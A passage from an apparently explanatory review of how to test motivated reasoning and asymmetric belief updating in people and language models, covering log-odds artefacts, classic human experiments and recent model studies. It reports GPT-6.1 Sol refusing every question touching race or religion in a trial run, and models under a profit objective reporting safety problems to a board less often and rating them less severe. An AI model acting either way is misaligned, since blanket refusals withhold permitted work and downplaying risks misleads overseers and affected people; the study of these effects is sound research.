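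Garrett and Sharot recommend adjusting for the size of a person's error, which removed the false bias from their participants who updated at random. But some Bayesians would still appear biased after this adjustment. For example, the two women with the healthy habit were equally wrong about the average, yet their updates differed.

### Extreme answers, wording and refusals in models

Near 0% and 100%, where many of a model's answers lie, small changes in probability produce large changes in log-odds. A model that follows Bayes' rule perfectly but rounds each answer to the nearest 5% would move from 10% to 25% after the supporting evidence, for a response weight of 1. After the contrary evidence, it would report 5% instead of 3.6%, for a response weight of 0.68. The rounding alone makes it seem to discount evidence against the claim. If it rounded to the nearest 10%, it would report 0% after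 the contrary evidence, and its log-odds would have fallen by an infinite amount.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how often models give extreme answers. Each model read a caption describing a picture and gave the probability of a statement about the scene. In separate calls, it answered again with an added sentence that made the statement more likely or less likely. In the three main models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and GPT-6.1 Sol), 25% to 42% of answers were either at most 5% or at least 95%. A model that answers 100% cannot raise its answer when given supporting evidence but can lower it when given contrary evidence, so it will look one-sided regardless of how it would have updated from a less extreme answer.

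When Jhang asked for five estimates with weights and averaged them, the share of extreme answers fell to between 4% and 14%. But the smaller models updated much less accurately. OLMo-2's average movement in the correct direction dropped from 20.0 points to 6.3, and the share of its updates that went the wrong way rose from about 16% to about 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by only 2.5 points. So a format that reduces extreme answers in one model may mostly add noise in another.

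Small changes in wording also had uneven effects. Jhang introduced the same added sentences either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that". The average changes were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Supporting, learned | Supporting, someone said | Contrary, learned | Contrary, someone said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | +15.0 | −21.3 | −18.3 |
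| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |

With the first wording, GPT-6.1 Sol responded about equally to supporting and contrary evidence. With the second, it seemed to favour supporting evidence by almost seven points, while OLMo-2 discounted only the supporting evidence. Jhang noticed these patterns after seeing the results and treats them as exploratory. The columns for supporting and contrary sentences also do not measure bias by themselves, because the sentences may not have been equally strong. But the sentences stayed the same when the introduction changed, so the wording did alter the balance. Giving welcome and unwelcome evidence identical introductions could therefore still create an asymmetry.

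The order of questions can matter as much. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) studied two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Bayesian hypocrisy" means using base rates while condemning someone else for using them. In the updating part of the study, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated which was the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

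In at least 99% of trials, the models put the figure for nurses at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires a posterior of 100%. When Claude gave these percentages first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave them last, its median posterior was 95%. The two answers are close in practice, but in log-odds 95% is infinitely far from 100%, so response weights calculated from such data would be meaningless.

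Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can also bring different answers. For asymmetry, an error in the prior is especially harmful because it counts twice:

rise after supporting evidence − fall after contrary evidence = sum of the two posteriors − 2 × prior

Suppose a model's typical prior is 50%, and it correctly moves to 66.7% after a hint in favour of a claim or 33.3% after a hint against it. Both changes are 16.7 points. If the model answers 47% when asked once for its prior, it will seem to rise by 19.7 points and fall by 13.7. Averaging repeated answers reduces this error, and averaging across many claims tends to cancel it, except near 0% or 100%, where the scale cuts off errors on one side.

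Refusals can remove one side of the data entirely. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every question about a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. Jhang removed such material before the main experiment, always dropping supporting and contrary sentences in pairs. Dropping only the refused answers would have been riskier, because if a model refuses to answer after the most damaging half of the unwelcome evidence, the remaining answers show only its response to mild criticism, and its average movement will look too small.

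### What a sound test reports

A neutral control should use the same priors, likelihood ratios and answer format as the main task. If it differs in any of these, it may also differ in headroom or rounding, and then comparing the two tasks will not remove the artefact. Researchers should report the control's upward and downward updates separately, because Burton and colleagues found an asymmetry between the two directions that had nothing to do with good or bad news.

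Each piece of welcome evidence needs an unwelcome counterpart of equal strength, such as likelihood ratios of 3 and ⅓. The experimenter should state these ratios in the task, because a model's own estimates may be 0%. Moderate priors also help. If the prior is between 20% and 80%, a single update with either ratio puts a Bayesian's posterior between 7.7% and 92.3%.

The analysis should use log-odds and report how many answers were exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers often replace these answers with nearby values because their log-odds are infinite, but the choice of value can determine the result. A move from 90% to 100% counts as a shift of 2.4 if 100% is replaced with 99%, and 4.7 if it is replaced with 99.9%. The analysis should also report whether the asymmetry appears with both replacements.

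To counterbalance the wording, a researcher uses each sentence as welcome evidence in half the runs and as unwelcome evidence in the other half, with the same introduction both times. The researcher should also vary the order of the questions. If a model refuses one member of a pair, the researcher should report the refusal and check the results without that pair.

The researcher should also run a simulated unbiased reasoner through the same analysis, giving it the real model's priors, rounding, noise and refusals. The researcher should justify the choice of simulation, because Shah and colleagues simulated Bayesians, Garrett and Sharot simulated people who changed their estimates at random, and each group's simulation supported its own position. Running both kinds takes little compute. If a simulated Bayesian that rounds to the nearest 5% produces response weights of 1 and 0.68, the same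 weights from a real model are no evidence that it prefers either answer.

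## How can a wish be told apart from a strong prior belief?

A researcher can avoid all of these artefacts and still mistake trust in a source for a wish for the source to be right. Someone who has good reason to trust the sources she agrees with will respond to their reports just as a motivated reasoner would. To tell trust from a wish, the researcher must either control how much people trust a source or look for responses that no amount of trust could justify.

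### Two explanations for the same answers

In an invented example, Anna and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a new policing policy reduces crime. Both have spent years checking the reports of a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper. Anna checked 20 reports from each and found that the left-wing paper got 16 right and the right-wing paper 11. Ben happened to check different reports and found the reverse.

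The left-wing paper reports that the policy works. Anna expects this paper to be right 80% of the time, so for her the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and her belief that the policy works rises to 80%. For Ben the ratio is only 1.2, and his belief rises to 55%. If the right-wing paper had instead reported that the policy fails, Anna would have moved to 45% and Ben to 20%. Both follow Bayes' rule and differ only in how far they trust each paper.

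Suppose Anna also hopes that the policy works. An analyst who assumes that both papers are right 80% of the time would give her response weights of 1 for the welcome report and 0.14 for the unwelcome one. Carla, who has found both papers right 80% of the time but discounts bad news because she wants the policy to work, could have the same weights. The analyst couldn't tell from their answers which woman's hopes were affecting how she updates.

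Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the observational equivalence problem. They describe an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus made most people more confident that humans are changing the climate, but did not change the confidence of well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have rejected the message because it was unwelcome, or they may already have had little faith in climate scientists. Even becoming more confident of the opposite of what a message says can be rational, for example when a listener thinks the speaker knows the facts but has interests opposed to her own.

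Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. Identifying it matters in practice because a more credible messenger may persuade someone who distrusts climate scientists, but is less likely to persuade someone who does not want the conclusion to be true.

Trust in a source can also depend on what it says. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, repeat an example about a manager who has reviewed an employee's work, spoken to a dozen of his colleagues and concluded that he is doing badly. Another colleague then praises the employee. The manager had no earlier reason to doubt this colleague, but can now reasonably suspect that the colleague is a poor judge. Hahn and Harris (2014) point out in *What Does It Mean to be Biased* that what a source says is often the only clue to its reliability.

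This effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose a woman is 90% sure of a claim and meets a stranger who she thinks is equally likely to be always right or just guessing. If he supports the claim, Bayes' rule raises her probability that he is always right to 64%. If he denies it, that probability falls to 17%. She would look strongly biased in the many studies of motivated reasoning that measure how reliable people find a piece of evidence. Yet her belief in the claim would rise to 96.4% or fall to 75%, which are equal changes in log-odds.

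But her trust would carry over to his next report. On an unrelated question, a stranger's report would have a likelihood ratio of 4.6 if he had agreed with her before and 1.4 if he had disagreed. Like Anna, she would come to trust sources that agree with her, even though she checked no reports and preferred no answer.

The political scientist Andrew Little stated the general problem in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021). For anyone influenced by a directional goal, there is a possible "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a reasoner without such a goal who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. In the simplest case, a wish adds a constant to a person's log-odds. If she would otherwise start at 50% and the wish adds 0.69, she will report 80% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 and 50% after evidence with a ratio of ½. A Bayesian who starts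 at 66.7% will report the same probabilities.

Comparing how Democrats and Republicans respond to the same information therefore cannot reveal a motive. But the equivalence also means that a Bayesian explanation that fits the data is not evidence against a motive.

### Kahan's design and the reply to it

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thought a careful experiment could still tell a wish from a strong prior belief. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) defines politically motivated reasoning as weighing evidence by whether accepting it would align one's beliefs with those of people who share one's values. The goal is to protect one's standing in that group.

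Kahan agrees that growing disagreement is not enough to show motivated reasoning. He imagines Democrats and Republicans who read a study of climate change and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of humans being the main cause. Daphne, a Democrat, rises from 33% to 60% and changes her mind. Rita, a Republican, rises only from 1% to 3%. Two other Republicans do not move because they had already read the study and taken it into account. The gap between the parties widens even though everyone has weighed the study fairly.

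Kahan therefore recommends giving everyone the same evidence and randomly varying what that evidence would mean for their group. In one experiment, he and his colleagues showed people a film of a protest. They told some viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. Viewers with the same cultural values disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked and screamed at passers-by, depending on which cause they thought the protest was for. Since everyone saw the same film, Kahan argues that viewers must have adjusted the weight of the evidence to suit their group.

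Kahan responds to the objection that people were relying on their prior beliefs. He argues that group loyalty shapes both a person's priors and the weight she gives to new evidence, so the two will be correlated even if the priors are not the cause. An experimenter can separate them by changing what a conclusion would mean for the group. Supporters of free markets rated evidence of climate change as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological response that could avoid restrictions on business. Opponents of free markets found the same evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for tighter emission limits. Kahan argues that people who were only defending their priors would not have responded to the article in this way. He also cites experiments on nanotechnology, in which information divided people along cultural lines even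 though few had an opinion beforehand.

Tappin and Gadsby answer that experiments of this type randomise the evidence but not the motive. Participants already have political views and many related beliefs, so changing what a piece of evidence supports changes both how welcome it is and how plausible it seems. For example, a viewer who believes that opponents of abortion are often aggressive could see aggression in ambiguous footage of them, whatever she wants to be true. The same objection applies to experiments that give AI agents identical data labelled as being about either alcohol or a vaccine, since a model has different priors about each.

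The geoengineering result is harder to explain by prior beliefs, because the experimenters varied the group's stake in the conclusion while keeping the climate evidence the same. But the article may also have changed people's trust in climate scientists. A reader who suspected them of wanting to regulate business might reasonably trust them more after learning that some are working on a technical solution. The nanotechnology result has a similar weakness, since people without an opinion on nanotechnology still have opinions on new technologies and the companies that sell them.

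An experimenter could try to randomise the motive. Tappin and Gadsby consider studies that tried this by threatening or affirming people's identities, and report mixed results. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that nobody has yet manipulated such a motive cleanly.

### Telling people how reliable the source is

The most direct solution is to state the odds, as Barron did with coloured balls. If Anna and Ben both accept that a source is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule requires them to respond equally to it, and any remaining difference will show up in their response weights. This fixes the strength of the evidence, but the experimenter has to assume that people believe the stated odds.

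Subjects may judge a source's reliability differently from the experimenter. Hahn and Harris review experiments from the 1960s in which people saw chips drawn from bags of known composition. People generally changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, partly because they misjudged how likely each bag was to produce a given sample. Bayes' rule predicted their answers better when researchers used people's own estimates of these probabilities instead of the true ones. An experimenter can therefore ask subjects how reliable they consider each source, then calculate their response weights once with her own reliability figures and once with theirs. If an asymmetry disappears when she uses the subjects' figures, it comes from their trust in the sources. She would still need to find out whether a wish had shaped that trust.

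In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared political beliefs with a Bayesian standard. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the standard. The researchers found little sign of the effect some psychologists suspect, in which clever people update in a more biased way because they are better at defending their party's position.

The main drawback of stating the odds is that it makes the task less realistic. As Little and Nunnari (2025) point out in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, news stories and political arguments do not come with a known probability of being correct. The remaining designs do not require the experimenter to know how strong the evidence is.

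### News that says nothing about its source

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) used the median design that he also applied to good news about the world. For one question, he told subjects that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each subject gave the median of her beliefs, a figure she thought as likely to be too high as too low. She then estimated the probability that a message that the true figure was higher or lower than her median came from the truthful source rather than the false one.

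Thaler models her answer as follows:

log-odds that the source is truthful = prior log-odds + log likelihood ratio of the message + φ × motive

The likelihood ratio of a message is the probability that a truthful source would send it divided by the probability that a false source would. A truthful source reports "higher" if the answer is above the participant's guess, and a false source does so if the answer is below it. The likelihood ratio of "higher" is therefore the probability she gives to the answer being above her guess divided by the probability she gives to it being below. If her guess is her median, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The same is true for "lower", so a Bayesian judges the source equally likely to be truthful after either message.

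The motive term measures how much more attractive it is to believe that the source is truthful than that it is false, given the message. For a Republican who wants to think that crime rose under Obama, the term is positive after "higher" and negative after "lower". The parameter φ measures her susceptibility to motives and is zero for a Bayesian. People who generally under-react to evidence do not distort the test, because the log likelihood ratio they under-react to is zero. People who neglect their priors do not distort it either, because they do so equally after both messages.

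This design removes the effect of prior beliefs without requiring everyone to have the same ones. In the earlier example, the woman who was 90% sure of a claim had good reason to doubt a stranger who denied it. If she had been 50% sure, she would have learned equally little about him whether he agreed or disagreed.

Thaler put nine politically charged questions to about 1,000 Americans. Those who preferred one party rated messages that favoured it as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the nine questions and larger among strong partisans. Thaler found the effect again in a preregistered replication a year later. With ratings averaging 57%, the gap corresponds to a shift of just under 0.2 in log-odds towards the answer a person's party would prefer.

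Thaler also asked neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages on these questions about 4 points less than news that favoured their party and about 5 points more than news that did not. So they seem to have given welcome messages too much credit and unwelcome ones too little.

The argument requires that people report their true medians. Some may have given an average instead, which would differ from the median if their beliefs were skewed. Thaler also asked for a lower and an upper bound, and found a similar bias when the guess lay exactly halfway between them. He also found no signs that people misreported their medians to earn more money on the question about the source.

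A Bayesian could still produce the main result if her first guess leaned away from her party's position. This might happen if she guessed hastily and moved towards her party on second thought. Thaler notes that people spent about equally long on welcome and unwelcome messages, but this does not rule out the explanation, because a second look could make someone more partisan whichever message she was reading.

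The design can also miss a motive. If a wish has already shifted a person's median and has no further effect, she will trust both messages equally. Thaler's results therefore show only how much a wish distorts people's responses to new information.

### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari's design relies on another property of Bayes' rule. A Bayesian's final belief does not depend on the order in which she receives the evidence, even if one piece of information changes the meaning of another. For example, a Bayesian who learns that a witness was drunk should end up with the same belief whether she learns this before or after hearing his testimony.

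A motivated reasoner's conclusion may depend on the order in which she receives information. Little and Nunnari build on a model from Little's *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (2025), in which a wish affects which information people take in. Someone who learns that her party supports a proposal may then pay little attention to the arguments against it. If she reads the arguments first, she cannot yet tell which ones are unwelcome. The model assumes that she does not later reassess everything she has read. She receives the same information in either order, and the only difference is whether she knows her party's position while reading the arguments.

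In the first experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans considered six real ballot propositions that politicians from both parties had supported and opposed, so the experimenters could truthfully present either party's politicians as supporters. Participants also read a short argument for or against each proposition, either before or after seeing the endorsements.

People rated arguments that matched their prior opinion about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised their stated chance of voting for the proposition by about 12 points, while a favourable argument rather than an unfavourable one raised it by about 4. These patterns are also consistent with people trusting their own judgement and their party's, though researchers have often treated them as signs of motivated reasoning. An endorsement had 0.8 points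 less effect when it came first, but that difference could easily be chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point.

The second experiment, also with 1,500 people, replaced the endorsements with a task. Participants had to write an argument for or against each of three propositions, with a bonus for persuasive writing, and the experimenters chose their side at random. All participants read four pieces of information, some before learning their side and others after. Among those who learned their side after reading, people who argued for a proposition were 7.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than people who argued against it. The difference was 11.8 points among those who learned their side before reading.

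Biased reading seems to explain only about half of the additional 4.7 points. Little and Nunnari asked for people's opinions after each piece of information. Between the first piece and the fourth, those who knew they would argue for a proposition moved about 2 points towards it, relative to those who knew they would argue against it. The rest may be because people who knew their side early shifted towards it twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote their argument. This analysis was not preregistered, and people were not significantly better at remembering information that suited their side.

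The experiment shows that an assigned role can bias a person's reading, but it does not show that the participants wished to believe what they were arguing. Someone who will earn a bonus for a persuasive argument has good reason to look for material she can use, even if she does not care whether the proposition is good.

The lack of an order effect in the first experiment is compatible with Thaler's results. His questions concerned facts that Americans already associate with a party, such as the effects of gun laws, while Little and Nunnari had to choose propositions without a clear partisan identity. Learning that a few politicians support a voting reform may not make someone want the reform to be good.

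The order design also can't detect a wish that changes only a person's starting belief, because it has the same effect in either order. Little and Nunnari say that hardly any experiment could detect such a wish, but they consider it less harmful in the long run, because people with different starting beliefs will converge if they keep receiving evidence.

### Comparing a fact with a hypothesis

*Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) takes its standard for updating from the participants themselves. The experiment asked 2,000 people about nine issues, including climate change and racial bias in policing. For each issue, participants guessed a relevant statistic, such as how many of the past 20 years NASA lists among the hottest on record. One group then learned the true figure, which was 19, and gave their opinions on climate change. Another group said what their opinions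 would be if they learned that the figure was 19. A control group gave their opinions without receiving a figure.

People who considered the figures as hypotheses said they would change their opinions, and their answers differed significantly from the control group's. People who learned the figures were true gave nearly the same answers as the control group. The gap came mainly from facts that did not suit a person's politics, which Lilley and Wheaton take as evidence of motivated reasoning.

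This comparison keeps the content of the information the same and lets each person decide how relevant it is. Someone who thinks temperature records have no bearing on climate policy can say so in both groups without looking biased. Lilley and Wheaton also tried to keep trust constant by asking what NASA reports instead of what is true.

They have to assume, however, that people can predict their own responses. People may exaggerate how open-minded they are, and Lilley and Wheaton expected many to want to appear open-minded. The hypothetical group also considered three different figures for each issue, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Comparing welcome and unwelcome facts does not fully solve this problem. Lilley and Wheaton classed a fact as unwelcome to a party's supporters if the other party's typical guess was closer to the truth, so unwelcome facts were usually also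 more surprising. People who exaggerate how much they would change their minds may do so most when the facts are surprising.

Some people in the hypothetical group later learned the true figures and gave their opinions again. They mostly kept to their predictions on the question they had answered before, but not on a closely related one. A week later, the gap had partly returned even on the original question. Committing to a response in advance seems to make people more consistent only for a short time and only on the specific question they answered.

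### A worked test for a language model

Experimenters have more control over a language model than over people. They can start many copies of it from the same point, give each copy a different message, and decide when each one learns which answer it is supposed to prefer. The following test adapts Thaler's design and uses invented numbers.

The experimenter first asks the model for its median estimate of the percentage of farms that increased their yields after switching to a certain fertiliser. The model answers 40%. The experimenter then tells it to help a client, and explains that a coin toss has decided whether the client will profit from a high figure or a low one. In a motive-free arm, the client gains nothing either way. Finally, a source tells the model that the true figure is higher or lower than 40%, and the model estimates the probability that the source is truthful. As in Thaler's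 experiment, the source is equally likely to be one that is always right or one that is always wrong.

A coin toss sets the client's interest and provides no evidence about fertiliser, so a Bayesian would give the same answers whatever that interest is. In Thaler's design, the assigned preference could already have shifted the median. Asking for the median before assigning a preference prevents this.

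The stated median may still not match what the model believes. A model that answers 40% may give a 56% chance that the true figure is higher when asked separately. A Bayesian with that belief would put the source's chance of being truthful at 56% after "higher" and 44% after "lower". This 12-point gap arises without any motive and is larger than the one Thaler found in people. The table shows what would happen if the client's interest also pushed the model's log-odds by 0.2 towards the profitable answer.

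| Client profits from | Trust in "higher" | Trust in "lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| A high figure | 60.9% | 39.1% |
| A low figure | 51.0% | 49.0% |

An experimenter who tested only clients that profit from a low figure would see almost no gap and might conclude that the model was unbiased. With only clients that profit from a high figure, she would see a gap of 22 points, more than half of it due to the faulty median. Comparing either row with the motive-free arm in log-odds gives the correct push of 0.2. She could also try other figures until the model gives each side a 50% chance, but she would still need the motive-free arm in case the model's answers vary with the wording.

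To adapt Little and Nunnari's design, the experimenter gives the model two paragraphs of evidence that the fertiliser works and two that it does not. A coin toss decides whether the model must write a case for the fertiliser or against it, and the model learns its side either before or after reading the evidence. The model should then state the probability that the fertiliser works before writing its case, so that its own argument cannot influence the answer.

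The order of a prompt can also affect a model's answers, as Vitali and Banaji found when they moved a question about base rates. The words "argue for the fertiliser" might affect an answer more at the start of a prompt than at the end, even if they do not change how the model weighs the evidence. A motive-free arm can control for this by using the same words in the same places to describe another writer's task. The next table shows invented results, each the difference in percentage points between the model's answers when the assigned side is "for" and when it is "against".

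| Whose side the prompt describes | Learned after the evidence | Learned before the evidence | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Another writer's | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Half of the 8-point order effect also appears in the motive-free arm, where the model has no side to defend. Without that arm, the experimenter would wrongly attribute all 8 points to the model's role.

Finding no order effect would be weaker evidence against motivated reasoning in a model than in a person. Little and Nunnari's prediction depends on people not reassessing what they have already read. A model usually has the whole text available when it answers, so it can discount unwelcome paragraphs even if it learns its side last. Its bias would then be equally strong in both orders.

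The experimenter can make the task more like human memory by having the model take notes on the evidence and then answer from the notes alone. If the model learns its assigned side only after taking the notes, that side cannot have influenced what it wrote down. The experimenter can then compare these notes with those of copies that knew their side from the start, and see which evidence each left out.

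## Do models learn more from good news when something is at stake?

There is little evidence that models learn more from good news when something is at stake. In 2024, a language model playing simulated slot machines seemed to learn far more from wins than from losses, but small neural networks trained only to win money show the same pattern. In a medical task, another model responded more strongly to bad news than to good. Few experiments have changed what a model stands to gain or lose while keeping the evidence the same, and those described below did not separately measure how strongly the model responded to welcome and unwelcome evidence.

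### Wins, losses and slot machines

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, which is now many generations old, in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024). They told the model that it would visit four casinos, each with two slot machines, and should win as much money as possible. Each play paid 50 cents or nothing. Some machines paid out a quarter of the time and others three quarters, and the model could learn which were which only from a list of its past plays. It made 96 choices in each of 50 runs.

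The researchers did not ask Claude what it believed about the machines. They inferred this from its choices, using a rule that psychologists call the Rescorla-Wagner model:

new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)

The value of a machine is the payout the player expects from it, and the player tends to choose the machine with the higher value. Schubert and colleagues used a version with one learning rate for payouts that are better than expected and another for payouts that are worse.

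The rates that best fitted Claude's choices were 0.87 for better outcomes and 0.10 for worse ones. If Claude expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise that expectation to about 47 cents, while a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. People showed a similar but weaker asymmetry in an earlier experiment. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychological tests for language models, uses the difference between the two rates as its measure of "optimism bias".

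In a second task, the prompt also showed what the machine Claude didn't choose would have paid. For that machine the bias reversed, and Claude learned more from losses than from wins. In a third task, someone else made half of the plays. Claude learned equally from that person's wins and losses, but it still learned more from its own wins than from its own losses, with learning rates of 0.35 and 0.08.

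Claude gave extra weight only to outcomes that suggested it had chosen well, which looks more like entrenchment than a preference for good news. If it had wanted the machines to pay well, it would also have given extra weight to another player's wins and to wins on machines it had just passed up, because both are good news for a player who can use the same machine next.

### Why an agent trained to win looks optimistic

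Schubert and colleagues then trained small neural networks from scratch on the same tasks, adjusting each network to increase its total winnings across many sets of machines with random payout rates. The training included no human text and did not reward pleasant beliefs. The networks won more than Claude or people did, but their choices still showed all three patterns.

Overestimating payouts can help a player who only has to pick the better machine. Suppose two machines pay out 10% and 40% of the time. A player who learned at Claude's rates of 0.87 and 0.10 would eventually value them, on average, as if they paid 49% and 85% of the time. Both estimates are far too high, but the gap grows from 30 points to 36, so the better machine is easier to pick out. When wins are common, the same rates make it harder to pick out, because machines that pay 60% and 90% of the time would seem to pay 93%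 and 99%. In earlier simulations cited by Schubert and colleagues, asymmetric learning also earned the most only under some patterns of reward.

Training pushed the networks towards winning money, which one could call a motive. But that goal alone can produce the asymmetry, so the asymmetry is poor evidence that the networks had a separate goal of believing that the machines pay well.

The fitted rates also may not describe beliefs at all. Suppose a Bayesian player starts by thinking that every payout rate is equally likely. She tries a machine, wins twice and then loses. The loss lowers her estimate of its payout rate from 75% to 60%, but she keeps playing it, because 60% is still better than the 50% she expects from the machine she hasn't tried. Someone who saw only her choices might conclude that she had ignored the loss.

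A habit of repeating one's own choices would look similar to asymmetric updating. It would make a player seem to ignore losses on the machine she chose and wins on the one she didn't, but it wouldn't affect what she seemed to learn from someone else's plays. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes language models that kept repeating their choices even when the evidence was ambiguous. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process could explain their results. Asking the model for each machine's payout rate would be a simple check. If Claude's fitted learning rates described how it formed beliefs, it should have said, if asked, that a machine paying a quarter of the time paid about three quarters of the time.

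### A model that responds more to bad news

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to state the probability that an intensive-care patient would need a mechanical ventilator within 24 hours. They took 4,545 moments from real patient records, kept the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment fixed, and made up the next set of measurements.

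In the strongest worsening condition, the patient took 14 more breaths per minute, oxygen saturation fell by 7 percentage points, and the patient needed 4 more litres of oxygen per minute. The matching improvement changed each measurement by the same amount in the other direction, as far as was physically possible. The table shows the average change in the model's estimate, in percentage points, and the gap that remains after dividing each change by its headroom.

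| Strength of evidence | After worsening | After improvement | Gap | Gap after headroom correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +16.4 | −11.7 | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | +30.9 | −18.7 | 12.1 | 0.061 |
| Strong | +45.2 | −25.6 | 19.7 | 0.158 |

The correction slightly reversed the gap for weak evidence, but the model still responded more to moderate and strong worsening.

Zeng and Zhang did not analyse log-odds, and the result on that scale depends on where the model's estimates started. If every patient had started at about 40%, the headroom figures would be roughly what the study found. From 40%, the average changes in log-odds after worsening and improvement are 0.66 and 0.52 for weak evidence, 1.29 and 0.90 for moderate evidence, and 2.16 and 1.37 for strong evidence, so bad news would have the larger effect at all three strengths. But if patients had typically started below about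 30%, good news would have the larger effect. The real estimates varied from patient to patient, so only the individual answers could show which effect was larger.

A bigger problem is that the matched measurements were probably not equally strong evidence. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, so a patient at 96% can fall by 7 points but rise by only 4. A fall to 89% is also a warning sign, while a doctor learns little from a rise to 100% in someone who was already breathing well. Such limits affect the strongest changes most often, which could explain why the gap grew with the strength of the evidence. Patients at low risk presumably had the least room to improve, which could also explain why, for strong evidence, the corrected gap was 0.324 among the patients with the lowest starting estimates and below 0.07 in the other three groups.

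If the asymmetry is real, caution might explain it. Missing a patient who is about to stop breathing is worse than raising a false alarm, so a careful doctor would act at a lower probability but leave the estimate itself unchanged. A model trained on medical writing may instead report a higher probability because a miss would be worse. This would bias its estimates towards the safe answer, which is the opposite of the bias that hoping for the patient's recovery would produce.

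Two changes to the design would help separate these explanations. Asking for the probability that the patient will *not* need a ventilator would show whether the model simply raises numbers more readily than it lowers them. A neutral control could use the same numbers for something harmless and state the likelihood ratios. Zeng and Zhang's controls either gave no new measurements or repeated the old ones. The model's estimates hardly moved in either case, so extra text alone did not cause the changes, but these controls don't test how the model treats good and bad news of equal strength. Zeng and Zhang also tested only one model in this part of the study, and its risk estimates were barely better than chance at identifying the patients who later needed ventilation.

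### Optimistic forecasts and optimistic updates

A model can make rosy forecasts and still treat new evidence fairly. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) measured forecasts and classed 14 of 16 models as optimistic. Each model gave the probability of success in each of 60 everyday situations, such as passing an exam, and separately gave the probability of failure. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. The score is the amount by which their sum exceeds 100%, and the paper counts a positive score as optimistic.

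The score is flawed because it does not depend on which probability is larger. A model that gives success 65% and failure 45% scores +10, and so does one that gives success 45% and failure 65%. A model that wrongly gives every project an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure scores zero. A positive score therefore shows that a model gives high probabilities to whatever it is asked about, not necessarily that it is optimistic. Cho and Koshiyama note that GPT-5.4-mini, which had one of the highest scores, overstated the chances of both success and failure.

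One of Cho and Koshiyama's side experiments comes closer to a test of updating. They added a sentence of encouraging or discouraging background to each situation, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a start-up. Encouraging sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and discouraging ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The pattern held in both GPT-5.4, which they class as optimistic, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they class as pessimistic, so the label did not predict which kind of news would move a model further. But the encouraging and discouraging sentences were not matched in strength, so the larger response to encouraging ones is not evidence of a bias towards good news.

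### Changing the stakes and keeping the evidence

None of these experiments varied what the model stood to gain or lose. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) appears to do so. It had GPT-4.1 play slot machines as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50. The rich character played an average of 1.1 rounds before stopping, and the poor one played 37.4.

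This is weak evidence about stakes, because the prompts also gave the characters different goals. They told the rich character to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to take calculated risks, so the difference in play may just reflect those instructions. The rich character also saw too few results to measure how it learned from them. In the poor character's sessions, the model's risk ratings hardly changed from the first round to the last, which Dubedy reads as a failure to update. But wins and losses could have moved the ratings in opposite directions and cancelled out. It would be better to compare the change after each win with the change after each loss, and to vary only the amount of money.

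*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes a more careful experiment, in which eight models read the same company documents but the objective in the prompt varied. Each document contained a worrying sign and a reassuring comment from an expert. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but were still below the level that required a report to the board. With no stated objective, the models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials. When the prompt told them to maximise profit, this fell to 60.5%, and they rated the same problems as less severe.

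One objection is that the models were following instructions. If they were, So replies, an instruction to put safety first should have made them stricter, but it had no detectable effect. This doesn't rule out the objection, because the company policies in every prompt already told the models to report worrying safety trends, and a further instruction may have added little.

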